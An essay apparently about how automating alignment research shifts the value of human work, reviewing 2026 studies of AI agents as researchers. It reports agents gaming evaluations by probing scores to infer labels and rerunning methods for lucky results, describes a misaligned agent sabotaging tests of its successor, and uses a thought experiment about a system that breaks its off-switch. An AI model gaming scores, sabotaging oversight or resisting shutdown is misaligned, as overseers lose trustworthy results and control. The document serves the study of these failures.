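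The result was also narrower than the score suggests. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that on tasks the agents had not worked on, the better of the two top methods recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. The other recovered 75% in mathematics and made coding worse. When Wen and colleagues tried a leading method on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production training system, the gain was half a point, which could have been noise. They suspect their simple implementation was at fault.

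The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. Some worked out correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Anthropic disqualified the hacks it found, and says it chose a problem "unusually well-suited to automation" because it had a single objective score.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a larger study from August, tested AI agents on ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. In each attempt, an agent proposed a training method, trained a small model with it for about half an hour, and received a score based on three to five public benchmarks.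 The evaluator calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed on each benchmark, then took the geometric mean, so a method that brought no improvement on one benchmark scored zero overall. The evaluator also rejected methods that clearly worsened the model's results on tests of general ability.

For comparison, 28 researchers each spent up to eight hours devising a method. They had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and all had written a paper on at least one of the failures. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while six researchers' ideas closed 20%, according to Anthropic's summary. Across all ten failures, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of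 the gap. Their leading methods also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts. The strongest researchers at the leading companies might also have done better with more time and stronger incentives. The benchmarks all approximate how a model behaves in real use, and nobody tested whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks. A monitor found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly rerunning an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance.

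The study also bears on the suggestion that researchers should write proposals for agents to carry out later. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well. This shows that on problems with a good measure of success, agents gained nothing from having a person choose where they started. It does not show that human ideas are useless, because agents in both groups had read the same survey of published work.

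Agents have also come close to matching a company's own alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. Its best solution closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8, which had the full alignment training. Someone starting a six-month project to improve scores on a well-known failure should therefore assume that agents could soon do much the same in days, and that the project is worth roughly what it achieves before then.

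Agents did much worse when they had no score to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers, with six days and $3,000 of model credits for each question. The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions close to those in the original papers. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, and within ten hours they had abandoned their most ambitious aims. When AI reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning it. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agents' papers as if reviewing for a conference. Both were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

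Two papers are a small sample, the graders knew that an AI system had written the work, and developers have since released stronger models. Still, when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with another company's system, it failed in nearly all the same ways. In the summer of 2026, agents could quickly beat earlier results on scored problems, but not yet on questions where they had to decide what would count as an answer.

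### Research that keeps more of its value

Four kinds of research lose less to automation, for different reasons.

**Making the first automated researchers trustworthy.** Most of the value of this work comes at or before the handover, so u is close to 1. Researchers cannot simply leave this work to the agents, because they would already need to trust the agents to accept their conclusions. Pistillo and colleagues describe how a misaligned agent could influence the training of its successor and sabotage the tests meant to catch the problem, so that each generation inherits the misalignment. Human review of agents is already limited. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people review about 50 of them. Work on better monitors can therefore be useful now, as can control evaluations, which test whether safeguards would hold if a model tried to get around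 them.

The exception applies only to safeguards that arrive in time. If a safeguard takes 18 months to develop and a company needs another six to adopt it, a two-year timeline leaves no room for delay. Agents can also do much of the programming and testing, and Chen and colleagues suggest having them work on benchmarks of such safeguards. But agents cannot decide on their own authority whether a safeguard is good enough to justify trusting them.

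**Work that is hard to automate safely.** Fast agents are of little use if nobody can tell whether their answers are right. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy ones, which do not. People can judge some fuzzy tasks reliably, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus, but the dangerous ones are those on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research contains many of these, because researchers cannot safely release a powerful model just to see whether it misbehaves, and so must judge how much indirect evidence proves.

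Agents could then produce a convincing but mistaken case that a model is safe, even without trying to deceive anyone. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice, and copies of one model are likely to share their mistakes. If ten papers each have a one-in-ten chance of being wrong, for unrelated reasons, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If they all rely on the same assumption, and it has a one-in-ten chance of being false, that chance rises to one in ten.

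For work like this, k should measure how quickly people get a result they can rely on, including time spent checking it. If a researcher needs a month to check something that would have taken her five months to produce, k cannot be more than 5. Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research on these questions also contains errors that nobody notices, so doing the work by hand now does not guarantee that it is right. But people are less likely than other copies of a model to repeat its mistakes, so an independent human result may expose an error that many copies share.

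The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more hopeful about much of the field. He sorts research by how people evaluate it. They judge "number go up" work by whether a score has improved, "normal science" by experiments and mathematics, and conceptual research, such as philosophy or an overall strategy for building AI safely, only by thinking and arguing about it. People have a good record of judging normal science, and Carlsmith puts most experimental alignment research in that group. He is much more worried about conceptual work, where experts often keep disagreeing.

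He also thinks automated experiments could help agents take on conceptual work. Agents could test many ways to help people judge research beyond their expertise. For example, developers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them. If such tests led to reliable methods, conceptual results would keep their special value only between the automation of experiments and the automation of arguments.

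Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building the first trustworthy automated researchers won't require major conceptual advances. If he is right, conceptual work has a low u, because most of its value comes later. It can still keep more of its value than experimental work if agents do little to speed it up. With u = 0.1 and k = 2, d is 0.55, about twice the d of an experiment with u = 0.2 and k = 10.

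**Turning vague worries into precise questions.** In the weak-supervision project, the agents worked to raise a score that came from earlier human research. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations. A good new measure could therefore become more valuable after automation, since thousands of agents could work at once to improve their scores on it.

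In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) expected near-full automation of most well-specified technical work in alignment within 6 to 12 months of March 2026. He expected AI to help researchers turn a concern into a precise question perhaps twice as fast, with no sudden improvement within 18 months. An example is defining deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims, precisely enough to be confident that a test measures it. With u = 0.2, a twofold speedup leaves d at 0.60, while a tenfold speedup leaves it at 0.28. Africa acknowledges that the quantitative evidence on this kind of work is limited. Even an incomplete attempt at it may help if automated researchers can use it as a starting point.

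A badly chosen measure can do harm on the same scale, because every agent that optimises for it inherits its flaws. Chen and colleagues found that agents that worked on only one benchmark produced no improvement that carried over to others. Some failures have no benchmark because they are very rare or appear only in the newest models, so somebody still has to notice them and work out how to measure them.

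**Training the people who will direct AI.** Doing a research project also makes the researcher more knowledgeable. Gietelink Oldenziel's *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* gives two simple models of how much this matters. In the additive model, people contribute an amount H of research, AI systems contribute A, and the total is H + A. An extra unit of human work always adds one unit, which becomes a smaller share of the total as A grows. In the multiplicative model, the total is H × A, where H is how well people understand the research and can direct it. If A is 10, an extra unit of H adds ten units to the total.

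Neither model fits all the evidence. Chen and colleagues tested human direction on seven failures and found that it added nothing, which is closer to the additive model. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested on open-ended questions lacked the kind of judgement that a good supervisor could have provided, which supports the multiplicative model. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) also supports the multiplicative model for now, because people still played a pivotal role in its experiments on creating benchmarks, particularly in coming up with ideas.

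The multiplier lasts only while people direct the work. One person replied to Gietelink Oldenziel that knowing how to supervise agents won't be the bottleneck for long, and that they would rather develop better ways to oversee AI because these would help everyone's research, not just their own. Pistillo and colleagues report that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and that leading companies expect to hand over the whole process in 2027 or 2028. On that timetable, someone who spends a year building expertise might have only a year or so to use it.

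A project's value also depends on what it teaches the researcher. Six months of writing code by hand mostly teaches her to do something that agents will do anyway. Deciding which experiment would settle a question, or working out why a good result looks suspicious, better prepares her to direct them. But what she learns improves only the work of the agents she directs herself, unless she passes it on.

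### If capabilities research speeds up first

AI systems may speed up capabilities research, which aims to make models more powerful, well before they speed up alignment research, so automation may not have the single date assumed so far. Bowkis and colleagues point out that capabilities researchers can usually train a model, measure its performance and try again, whereas alignment researchers lack such a direct signal. Chen and colleagues expect this difference to grow. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour of training to test, but harder failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days.

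An informal forecast of when AI would make research ten times as fast came to a similar conclusion. It scored five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research on factors such as the quality of feedback and the amount of engineering involved. The capabilities areas generally scored higher, except for work on better pretraining algorithms, which needs a great deal of computing power. Alignment theory scored lowest. The scores are one person's judgement after about a week's thought, and they assume that progress in capabilities will not depend much on new insights. If it does, the gap could be smaller. It could also be smaller because, Carlsmith argues, companies have commercial reasons to solve the problem of evaluating fuzzy work, and alignment researchers could use the same solutions.

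A gap of even a year would raise u for some alignment results. During that year, companies would be building much more powerful models while alignment researchers still worked at close to their present speed. Any safeguard or test that already existed could be used immediately, and agents could not yet easily replace it. u would rise little for results that matter only for systems several generations later.

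Nobody can predict which kinds of research AI will automate first well enough to rely on a single value of k. A researcher with u = 0.2 who thinks a twofold and a tenfold speedup are equally likely should average the two discount factors, 0.60 and 0.28, to get 0.44. That is well above the 0.28 she would get by assuming that agents will certainly be good at her kind of work.

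## Unfinished agendas as starting points for automated researchers

The discount factor d applies to results that automated researchers would soon have reached anyway. But they may never reach some results, because neither they nor the people directing them choose to work on the problem. Half-finished research on such a problem could be valuable mainly because it gets automated researchers to work on it.

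Vladimir_Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, makes this argument in three paragraphs. It has three steps:

1. Somebody has to choose what automated researchers work on, and if people don't, the AI systems will.
2. People can choose a direction better, and steer AI systems along it better, if somebody has already partly worked it out.
3. Partial progress on an agenda is therefore valuable even if people alone would need decades to finish it.

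His main example is agent foundations, the theory of idealised reasoning and choice. Work on interpretability or on controlling current models is more likely to be useful before the handover, so the argument is less needed to justify it.

The argument began as a comment on alignment researcher Abram Demski's page for short posts. After hearing a podcast with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, Demski had listed his priorities, the first of which was to develop a safer kind of AI technology that companies could switch to if they saw warning signs in their current models. This could mean anything from making small changes to those models to inventing a new theory, and Demski thought the choice depended partly on timelines. Vladimir_Nesov replied that even the slowest route was worth starting, because AI systems could continue it. Another participant objected that an almost ready alternative is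 very different from an idea that AI could elaborate. Nesov answered that with only two years left, no new theory could replace the largest models without some help from AI, so what mattered was how far AI could take it.

Vladimir_Nesov's argument for slow research would apply even if the researcher were certain that the handover was two years away, as long as people still controlled the AI systems at that point, or the systems were aligned well enough to be trying to help. It doesn't rely on the common defense that short timelines may be wrong. Nor does it rely on a point added by David Manheim, who agreed with the post, that superintelligence could still be a long way off even if early general-purpose systems arrive soon. One commenter thought the systems would be too misaligned to trust. In that case a half-finished agenda would not help, but neither would any other plan that relies on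 automated alignment research.

A simple formula shows what the argument depends on. Let W be the value of what automated researchers would achieve on the agenda, and W′ the value of what they would achieve with the same effort elsewhere. If human work on the agenda raises the chance that they pursue it by Δq, that work is worth

Δq × (W − W′)

Suppose an unfinished agenda is worth W = 100 if automated researchers pursue it, their alternative is worth W′ = 60, and working on the agenda now raises the chance that they pursue it from 5% to 15%. That work is then worth 0.10 × (100 − 60) = 4. If W is only 30, the work is worth 0.10 × (30 − 60) = −3, because it draws automated researchers away from something better. Partial progress may also raise W by giving them a better start.

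### Do automated researchers need people to choose a direction?

*We should try to automate AI safety work asap* argues that building a very capable AI system and asking it to solve alignment would be a bad plan, partly because people would first need a reason to trust the system. This is a good reason for people to check the direction an AI system chooses, but it doesn't show that people would choose a better one.

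The best evidence that unfinished agendas might not help automated researchers is the study of ten alignment failures, in which agents that started from a researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), another account of that study, reports that giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either.

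But the agents that chose for themselves mostly followed published human work. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, as an earlier paper had done. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Without their survey of the literature, agents working on sycophancy closed 20.7% of the gap instead of 29.4%, though each figure comes from a single run. If automated researchers tend to follow the largest body of published work, they may give little attention to an agenda that few people have written about. These results support the first step of the argument more than the comparison of starting ideas weakens it.

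Developers can also push agents away from the usual approach without giving them a human agenda. When Chen and colleagues had a model reject proposals that were not novel enough, the novelty score of the winning method for sycophancy rose from 39 to 64, while the human ideas scored 36. The more novel methods did much better than the usual ones in audits of power seeking, but worse in audits of sycophancy. Asking for novelty produces variety, but someone still has to decide which unusual direction is worth following.

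The starting points that helped agents in the project on weak supervision were deliberately vague. Wen and colleagues also tried a large pool of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance, and progress was much worse. Many of the ideas sounded principled but failed in practice, and agents that committed to them wasted computing power. The trials were informal and the ideas didn't come from people, but the results suggest that a detailed plan can be less useful than a clear problem that leaves the method open.

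All of these experiments had a score to improve, but agent foundations has none. As Carlsmith argues, people find conceptual work of this kind harder to evaluate, so agents that choose their own direction in that field could go wrong for much longer before anyone noticed.

### Who would take up the agenda?

Explaining an agenda well doesn't ensure that automated researchers will pursue it. In the most popular reply to Vladimir_Nesov, Nikola Jurkovic argued that the leaders of AI companies, or AI systems they defer to, will decide what the automated workforce does. If the leaders don't respect an agenda, the agents are unlikely to pursue it, and the work put into it will probably be wasted. He concluded that researchers should focus on credibility and on a widely accepted account of how their work would reduce risk. He acknowledged that AI systems might see the value of an unpopular agenda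 and persuade the leaders.

John Wentworth, who works on agent foundations, replied that company leaders would matter much less than this. He said that no company had a lasting lead and that each sold models close to its best. As long as one company kept doing so, outside researchers could use AI systems to pursue their own agendas without anyone's permission. He thought outside researchers should learn to use automated researchers well rather than try to win over the companies.

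Other commenters doubted that outsiders would have enough access. Lucas Teixeira expected companies to keep most of their computing power for their own research once that research was automated. An outside project could then speed up and still fall further behind work on making AI more powerful. Thane Ruthenis thought companies might stop selling access to their best models, for instance because the models had become too useful for cyberattacks, or might sell it only to large, vetted customers. If progress accelerated, models 90 days behind the best could be as far behind as GPT-2 was behind GPT-4. Wentworth answered that only one company would need to sell access, and that he doubted computing power would limit alignment research.

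Wentworth's position looks strong on cost for theoretical work. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour for the model behind each agent, compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher. A small research group could afford the $40,000 that 10,000 agent-hours would cost. Theorists also need few of the graphics processors that experiments require. But more capable models may cost more, and a low price doesn't help if companies won't sell them. Wentworth's answer therefore depends on companies continuing to release models about as freely as they did when he wrote in April 2025.

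The disagreement affects how much a written record matters. If Wentworth is right, a researcher can direct the agents herself and explain things as they come up, so she can leave much of her thinking unwritten. If Jurkovic is right, people inside a company who have never met her must understand the agenda and believe in it, perhaps without being able to ask her questions. She can't know which will happen, so she has some reason to write for strangers even if she hopes to direct the agents herself.

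### Further progress or a clearer account?

The argument supports both new research and writing up past work. A researcher can take the agenda further, perhaps by replacing a vague concept with a precise one, or she can write up what she has already worked out so that somebody else can continue. Which she should do next depends partly on which of the two is scarcer.

Researchers in agent foundations try to work out what an agent is and what it would mean for an agent to be aligned, whatever it is made of. They hope to prove that some designs cannot be safe and to find conditions that every safe design must meet. Eventually, they want to use this theory to design systems that stay safe even when able to examine and change themselves.

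AI systems have been of limited help with the most original part of this work. In a 2026 forum discussion, *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, one researcher described models as "almost always useless" for anything novel. The researcher found them most useful for finding known facts, which they could occasionally combine into a technically dense but conceptually simple proof. The researcher was still testing newer models and had not reached a verdict on them. This is the experience of one pair of collaborators, and it may soon be out of date because models have improved quickly.

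New concepts are therefore scarce, at least for now. A participant in the discussion on Demski's page thought that defining the boundaries of a new research area was among the longest projects, so people could still contribute to it after AI had automated much of the other work. But a researcher cannot count on finding a good new concept in the two years she has left. Proving more theorems about existing concepts would be easier, but AI agents will probably take over that work early because a computer can check a proof.

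Clear accounts of the existing agendas are also scarce. Even people who follow agent foundations closely disagree about its purpose. One critic described it as reasoning about idealised superintelligent systems and complained that it had never connected these to real ones. A researcher in the field replied that this was a misconception and that he wanted a theory of agency that made testable predictions about current and near-future systems.

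Such confusion would affect automated researchers too. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of how an agent should reason when the world is too complicated for it to model precisely. One participant on Demski's page expected any practical version to be a modest change in how developers train language models, perhaps making them more cautious when uncertain. Another did not think safer language-model agents were a viable route to alignment, and wanted to develop a theory of agents before deciding which approaches were promising. An automated team given only the mathematics would not know which aim to pursue.

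If an experienced theorist has years of unrecorded thinking, a clear account of it is probably scarcer than her next theorem. She can write a useful account in weeks. Models that are good at finding and combining known facts can use only what somebody has written down. A newcomer has less to explain and may contribute more by working on the problem.

### A tenfold loss, and the risk of entrenching bad ideas

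Charbel-Raphaël, another commenter, agreed with Vladimir_Nesov that an automated researcher would probably do better with a half-finished paper on decision theory than with nothing. But he estimated that short timelines still make long-term research about ten times less useful, and thought that any time spent on it was taken from policy work or safety work on existing systems. He did not explain how he got the factor of ten.

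How much a tenfold loss matters depends on what the researcher would do instead. Suppose her theoretical work would be worth three times as much as experiments if she had decades. After a tenfold loss, it is worth 0.3 times as much, provided the experiments keep their full value. If agents will soon do those experiments, and the experiments therefore keep only 28% of their value, the two are worth roughly the same (0.3/0.28). Wen and colleagues hope that automating well-specified problems will free people to work on vaguer and riskier ones. But work on making the first automated researchers trustworthy keeps most of its value, and policy work may too, so a theorist who could do either well has a much weaker case for continuing with theory.

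Charbel-Raphaël also worried that current research in agent foundations might be misguided, and that passing it to automated researchers could entrench bad ideas. He suggested giving the researchers less but higher-quality guidance, perhaps about method or verification. If the research is misguided, W is smaller than W′ in the formula, and raising the chance that agents pursue the agenda does harm.

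The worry is more serious if agents find it hard to abandon a bad start. They can do it when they have a score to guide them. When Chen and colleagues set agents to work on jailbreaks and on models that conceal uncertainty, the agents changed their training method once another performed better. But Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on open-ended questions and found that they struggled to find new approaches, and could not effectively backtrack from failing ones, when the evidence went against their first hypotheses. Agent foundations is closer to the open-ended case, so the risk is greatest for the kind of agenda that the argument is meant to defend.

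Charbel-Raphaël's last objection was that the argument might be motivated reasoning. Theorists who fear that short timelines make their work pointless have an obvious reason to like an argument that it is still useful. Another commenter called the post "cope". This suspicion doesn't refute any step of the argument, but a theorist should be wary of her own estimates of W and Δq, because those are the two numbers she is most likely to inflate.

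She can check her use of the argument in two ways. First, it applies to every unfinished agenda, including ones she considers hopeless, so it gives her no reason to prefer her own to a rival's. When a commenter asked whether it covered a speculative scheme for emulating a brain without scanning one, another replied that the key was still to distinguish good ideas from bad. Second, the argument should change how she works. Jurkovic listed several changes, such as building credibility, preparing to supervise agents, and putting off projects that need a lot of engineering. If she accepts the argument but works as before, she is probably using it as an excuse.

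### Two automated teams

A record of an agenda can contain a statement of the problem, the partial results, and the reasons for choosing the agenda, including what would count against it. Suppose a theorist has spent five years looking for a way to design an AI system that never gains by stopping people from switching it off. Her record might contain the following:

| Part of the record | What she writes |
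|---|---|
| Problem statement | Find a decision rule under which the system has no reason to protect itself from being switched off |
| Partial results | A rule that credits the system with exactly what it loses when people switch it off, so that it is indifferent. The proof covers a single decision, not a long plan |
| Reasons | She expected developers to write a system's goal explicitly, so they could add the credit to it. She rejected a rival approach, in which the system is unsure what people want and treats their reaching for the switch as evidence of a mistake, because it might stop deferring once it felt sure. She would give up on indifference if an indifferent system let the switch break |

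Of the three, the partial results are what capable automated researchers could most likely replace. One commenter compared the situation to research on ageing, where people must collect data for decades before AI can analyse it. Theorists have no such data, and a strong system might rederive five years of lemmas in a week. It could also come up with its own reasons for choosing the approach, but it could not learn the original researcher's reasons unless she recorded them.

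Suppose one automated team receives only the agenda, meaning the problem statement and the partial results. The team extends the rule to longer plans and finds that the system won't repair a broken switch, because repairs take effort and the system gains nothing from them. The team treats this as a gap in the rule and adds a reward for repairs. The system now has a reason to break the switch to earn the reward for fixing it, so the team looks for another patch. Each step is a sensible response to the one before, and nothing in the agenda gives the team a reason to stop.

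Another team receives the reasons as well, and begins by checking whether developers write goals explicitly. If AI systems learn their goals through training instead, there may be nowhere to add the credit, and the theorist's main reason for preferring indifference no longer holds. The team can then reconsider the approach she rejected. If developers do write explicit goals, the team continues with indifference, but when the switch breaks, it recognises the result that she said would make her give up. If the check takes five agent-days and a mistaken start would waste 100, checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistaken start is above one in twenty.

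The reasons help because they connect a failure to its cause. Wen and colleagues describe a similar benefit within a single project. A search procedure that uses only the final score may abandon a whole direction after one bad run, while an agent that reads the training logs may find that a poor setting caused the failure, correct it, and get a strong result. Similarly, a team that knows why the theorist rejected an approach can tell whether her objection still applies.

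Her condition for giving up is also useful because she wrote it before anyone knew the result. Chen and colleagues required each agent to write a fixed description of its method before seeing a score, so that it could not invent a justification afterwards. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, warns that agents are likely to make mistakes unlike human ones. Human reviewers who miss such a mistake may still notice that the team has met the theorist's condition for giving up but kept going.

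But her reasons could also entrench her approach further. She may have spent only a month on the rival approach, and a stronger mathematician might be able to overcome her objection to it, but a team that reads her confident rejection may never try. The team that received only the agenda doesn't know she rejected anything, and might arrive at the rival approach independently and make it work. The effect would be worse if the agents tended to agree with whatever they read, or if her stated reasons were not her real ones. For example, she may have chosen indifference because her supervisor worked on it, and found the argument about explicit goals later. The team would then test an assumption that had little to do with her choice.

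She can reduce the danger by recording, with each rejection, how hard she tried and what would have to change for the approach to work. For example, she could write "I could not stop the system from becoming overconfident, and gave up after a month" instead of "It fails", which discourages another attempt. She should also describe the rival approach as its supporters would, since a team cannot reconsider one that it knows only from a one-line dismissal.

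Whoever directs the agents can also help by varying what teams read at the start. Liu and colleagues found that records of past attempts can sometimes narrow an agent's search, so giving every team the same account would be risky. Agents are cheap to run, so some teams could start with only the problem statement, and read the partial results and the reasons only after committing to their own plan. If they independently chose indifference, that would be some evidence for it, though weaker if they had learned from the same literature as the theorist. If they chose something else, they could compare their reasons with hers before spending months on either approach.

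## What AI researchers gain from written records

The two automated teams are imaginary. Real agents might do no better with the theorist's reasons than without them, either because they already judge research as well as she does or because they judge it worse but can't use what she wrote. Researchers have tested both possibilities, but hardly any of their experiments involve the kind of record she would write.

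### How far models' judgement falls short

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how well models predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. They started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for a fellowship programme at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted these proposals, then wrote 135 new proposals to answer 45 such questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the new proposals from 1 to 5. For each question, four of them scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores.

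Before the discussions, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's 53% of the time, barely more often than chance. Discussion alone did not increase agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only for preferences that a researcher had discussed and marked as strongly confident. Baig and colleagues attribute 23% of the disagreements to different expectations, such as whether a technique would work in new settings, 21% to different views of how much importance, novelty and feasibility should count, and 17% to someone misreading the proposal.

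The final test has 92 pairs in which a strongly confident researcher scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Other researchers agreed with these choices an estimated 77% of the time. The estimate is indirect because the scores for the two proposals could come from different people. Agreement was 83% on pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals, but there were only 50 of these.

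The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time at its highest effort setting, where it reasoned longest, and 48% at its lowest. The other frontier models did no better than chance, given a margin of error of about ten points either way.

Part of Fable 5's shortfall came from judging proposals on the wrong criterion. It scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, so it must have done worse than chance on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. On those 18 pairs, models tended to pick whichever proposal answered the question better, although raters were not supposed to focus on this under the scoring guide. Hiding the question raised accuracy on these pairs by 17 points.

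The scores measure agreement with ten researchers. Nobody carried out the proposals, so a model that disagreed with the researchers may sometimes have been right. The results date from August 2026, and developers have released newer models since.

Anthropic tested Claude models on smaller decisions, made in the middle of a project. From January to March 2026, its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing, and Anthropic found 129 points in those sessions where the researcher had taken a detour. Several Claude models saw only the work up to each point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in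 April 2026.

Models had an easy opponent in this test, because Anthropic had deliberately chosen points where the person went wrong. On a separate set of 127 points where the researcher had chosen well, models won only about 20% of the time. Suppose that a share w of a researcher's decisions are detours and the rest are good choices. Mythos Preview would then win

0.64w + 0.20(1 − w)

of the time, which is more than half only if w is above 0.68. A researcher would therefore have to go wrong in over two thirds of her decisions before the model became the better guide. This is a rough figure, since most real decisions are probably neither clear detours nor clearly good. But the model can still be useful as a second opinion, and it was improving quickly.

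An informal study tested models on a larger planning task, choosing the follow-up experiments that turn a first finding into a convincing paper. Its author hid everything in four alignment papers except the main finding and asked seven models for up to 64 follow-ups each. Together, the models proposed all 8 hidden experiments from one paper, 10 of 12 from another and 7 of 9 from a third, but only 2 of 7 from the fourth. The fourth paper was about models that misbehave only when a prompt resembles their harmful training data. The five experiments the models missed from that paper all concerned a remedy from a different line of research, in which developers train a model with a prompt that openly asks for bad behaviour so that it does not learn to behave badly without one.

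A reader found a mistake in the study's first chart, which marked two models as having memorised one of the papers, even though one of the models, Claude Haiku 4.5, had come out two months before that paper. The author had only asked the models whether they recognised the text. He accepted the correction and ran a new check that asked for the authors' names, though the reader thought it would be better to ask what the models remembered of the contents. Neither thought memorisation had affected the main results. The reader worried more about the small number of papers and runs, and also doubted that most papers have one natural set of follow-ups, which matters because the test gives no credit to a model that proposes a different but equally sensible experiment.

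If the pattern holds for more papers, models can generate the routine controls without help, so researchers can leave those out of their records and use the time to explain their unexpected choices.

Better judgement may also matter less on problems where every result has a score. Wen and colleagues doubt that automated researchers need taste there, because trying many different ideas may work just as well. The theorist's problem has no such score, so agents working on it can't make up for poor judgement by trying many ideas.

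### Can models learn judgement from examples?

One explanation for models' poor judgement is that they learn from a literature that leaves out failures. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) had AI agents try to produce four machine learning papers, from idea to finished text. Three attempts failed. The fourth showed why a plausible way of detecting jailbreaks does not work, and a conference that required AI systems as first authors accepted it. Weak taste in designing experiments was one of six recurring problems.

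Trehan and Chopra connect this kind of problem to an observation by the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who worked with GPT-5 Pro on unsolved problems and found it often too confident that existing methods would work. They were not surprised, since mathematicians seldom explain in print why the obvious strategy fails. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require training two similar models, one with records of failure and one without.

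In a small-scale precedent from chemistry, Paul Raccuglia and colleagues trained a model in 2016 on reactions from old laboratory notebooks, including many unpublished failures. The conditions the model chose for new reactions succeeded more often than the ones chemists chose. But every entry in those notebooks described the same kind of experiment, with similar variables and a clear outcome. Alignment researchers' failures have much less in common, so a model would need either far more of them to find a pattern or the researchers' explanations of what went wrong.

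Baig and colleagues tried giving models the researchers' judgements to read. They compared four conditions: no help, the written guide the human raters had used, examples of the raters' preferences on other questions, and both together. Fable 5 scored 46% with no help, 60% with the guide, and 59% with both. Examples raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 48% to 54% but lowered Claude Opus 5's from 51% to 41%.

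These differences are small for a test of this size, but the models' own explanations support the same conclusion. Models given examples often relied on crude rules, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher tended to like. A model that only reads a long list of recorded choices may therefore learn less about taste than one might hope. Training on thousands of choices could work better. Part of the guide's advantage also came from helping models understand the task, because it told them what the researchers were scoring.

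The result suggests that if a researcher tries to pass on her judgement by recording only that she preferred one project to another, a model may wrongly conclude that she likes the chosen project's method. Adding a sentence that gives her reason would make that mistake less likely, though the experiment did not test this.

### Fuller records of published work

The largest experiment on written records comes from Liu and colleagues, who also found that papers fully specify only 45.4% of what an agent needs to reproduce them. They propose replacing the paper with a folder of files that an agent can search:

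- **Claims.** Each claim comes with the experiments that support it and a statement of what would refute it.
- **Code.** The settings come with the reason for each value and the range worth trying.
- **History.** A branching record lists the questions, decisions and experiments. Each dead end has an entry giving the hypothesis, how it failed and the lesson.
- **Results.** The raw numbers and logs sit apart from everything else, so that somebody can hide them from an agent that is supposed to reproduce them.

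The agent uses a short index to decide which file to open. Liu and colleagues also built a program that writes such a record from a researcher's conversations with a coding agent, but their experiments used records that an AI system had compiled afterwards from existing material.

They first checked whether agents could find information in these records. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 450 questions, 15 about each of 23 machine learning papers and 7 tasks from RE-Bench, METR's set of open-ended engineering problems in AI research. For every question, one copy of the model had the record, and another had the paper and its code, if published. The RE-Bench tasks have no papers, so a model wrote one for each from the official solution.

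| What the questions asked about | Number | Correct with the record | Correct with paper and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods and results | 300 | 95.6% | 80.8% |
| Settings and practical details | 115 | 92.6% | 67.8% |
| Failed attempts | 35 | 81.4% | 15.7% |
| All questions | 450 | 93.7% | 72.4% |

The widest gap is the least surprising, because the papers and code contained almost nothing about failed attempts. Besides the papers and code, Liu and colleagues compiled the records from two sources that an ordinary reader never sees: experts' checklists of what each reproduction requires and logs of earlier agents' work on the RE-Bench tasks. The test therefore shows that agents can find information once somebody has written it down, but not how much of the gain came from the format.

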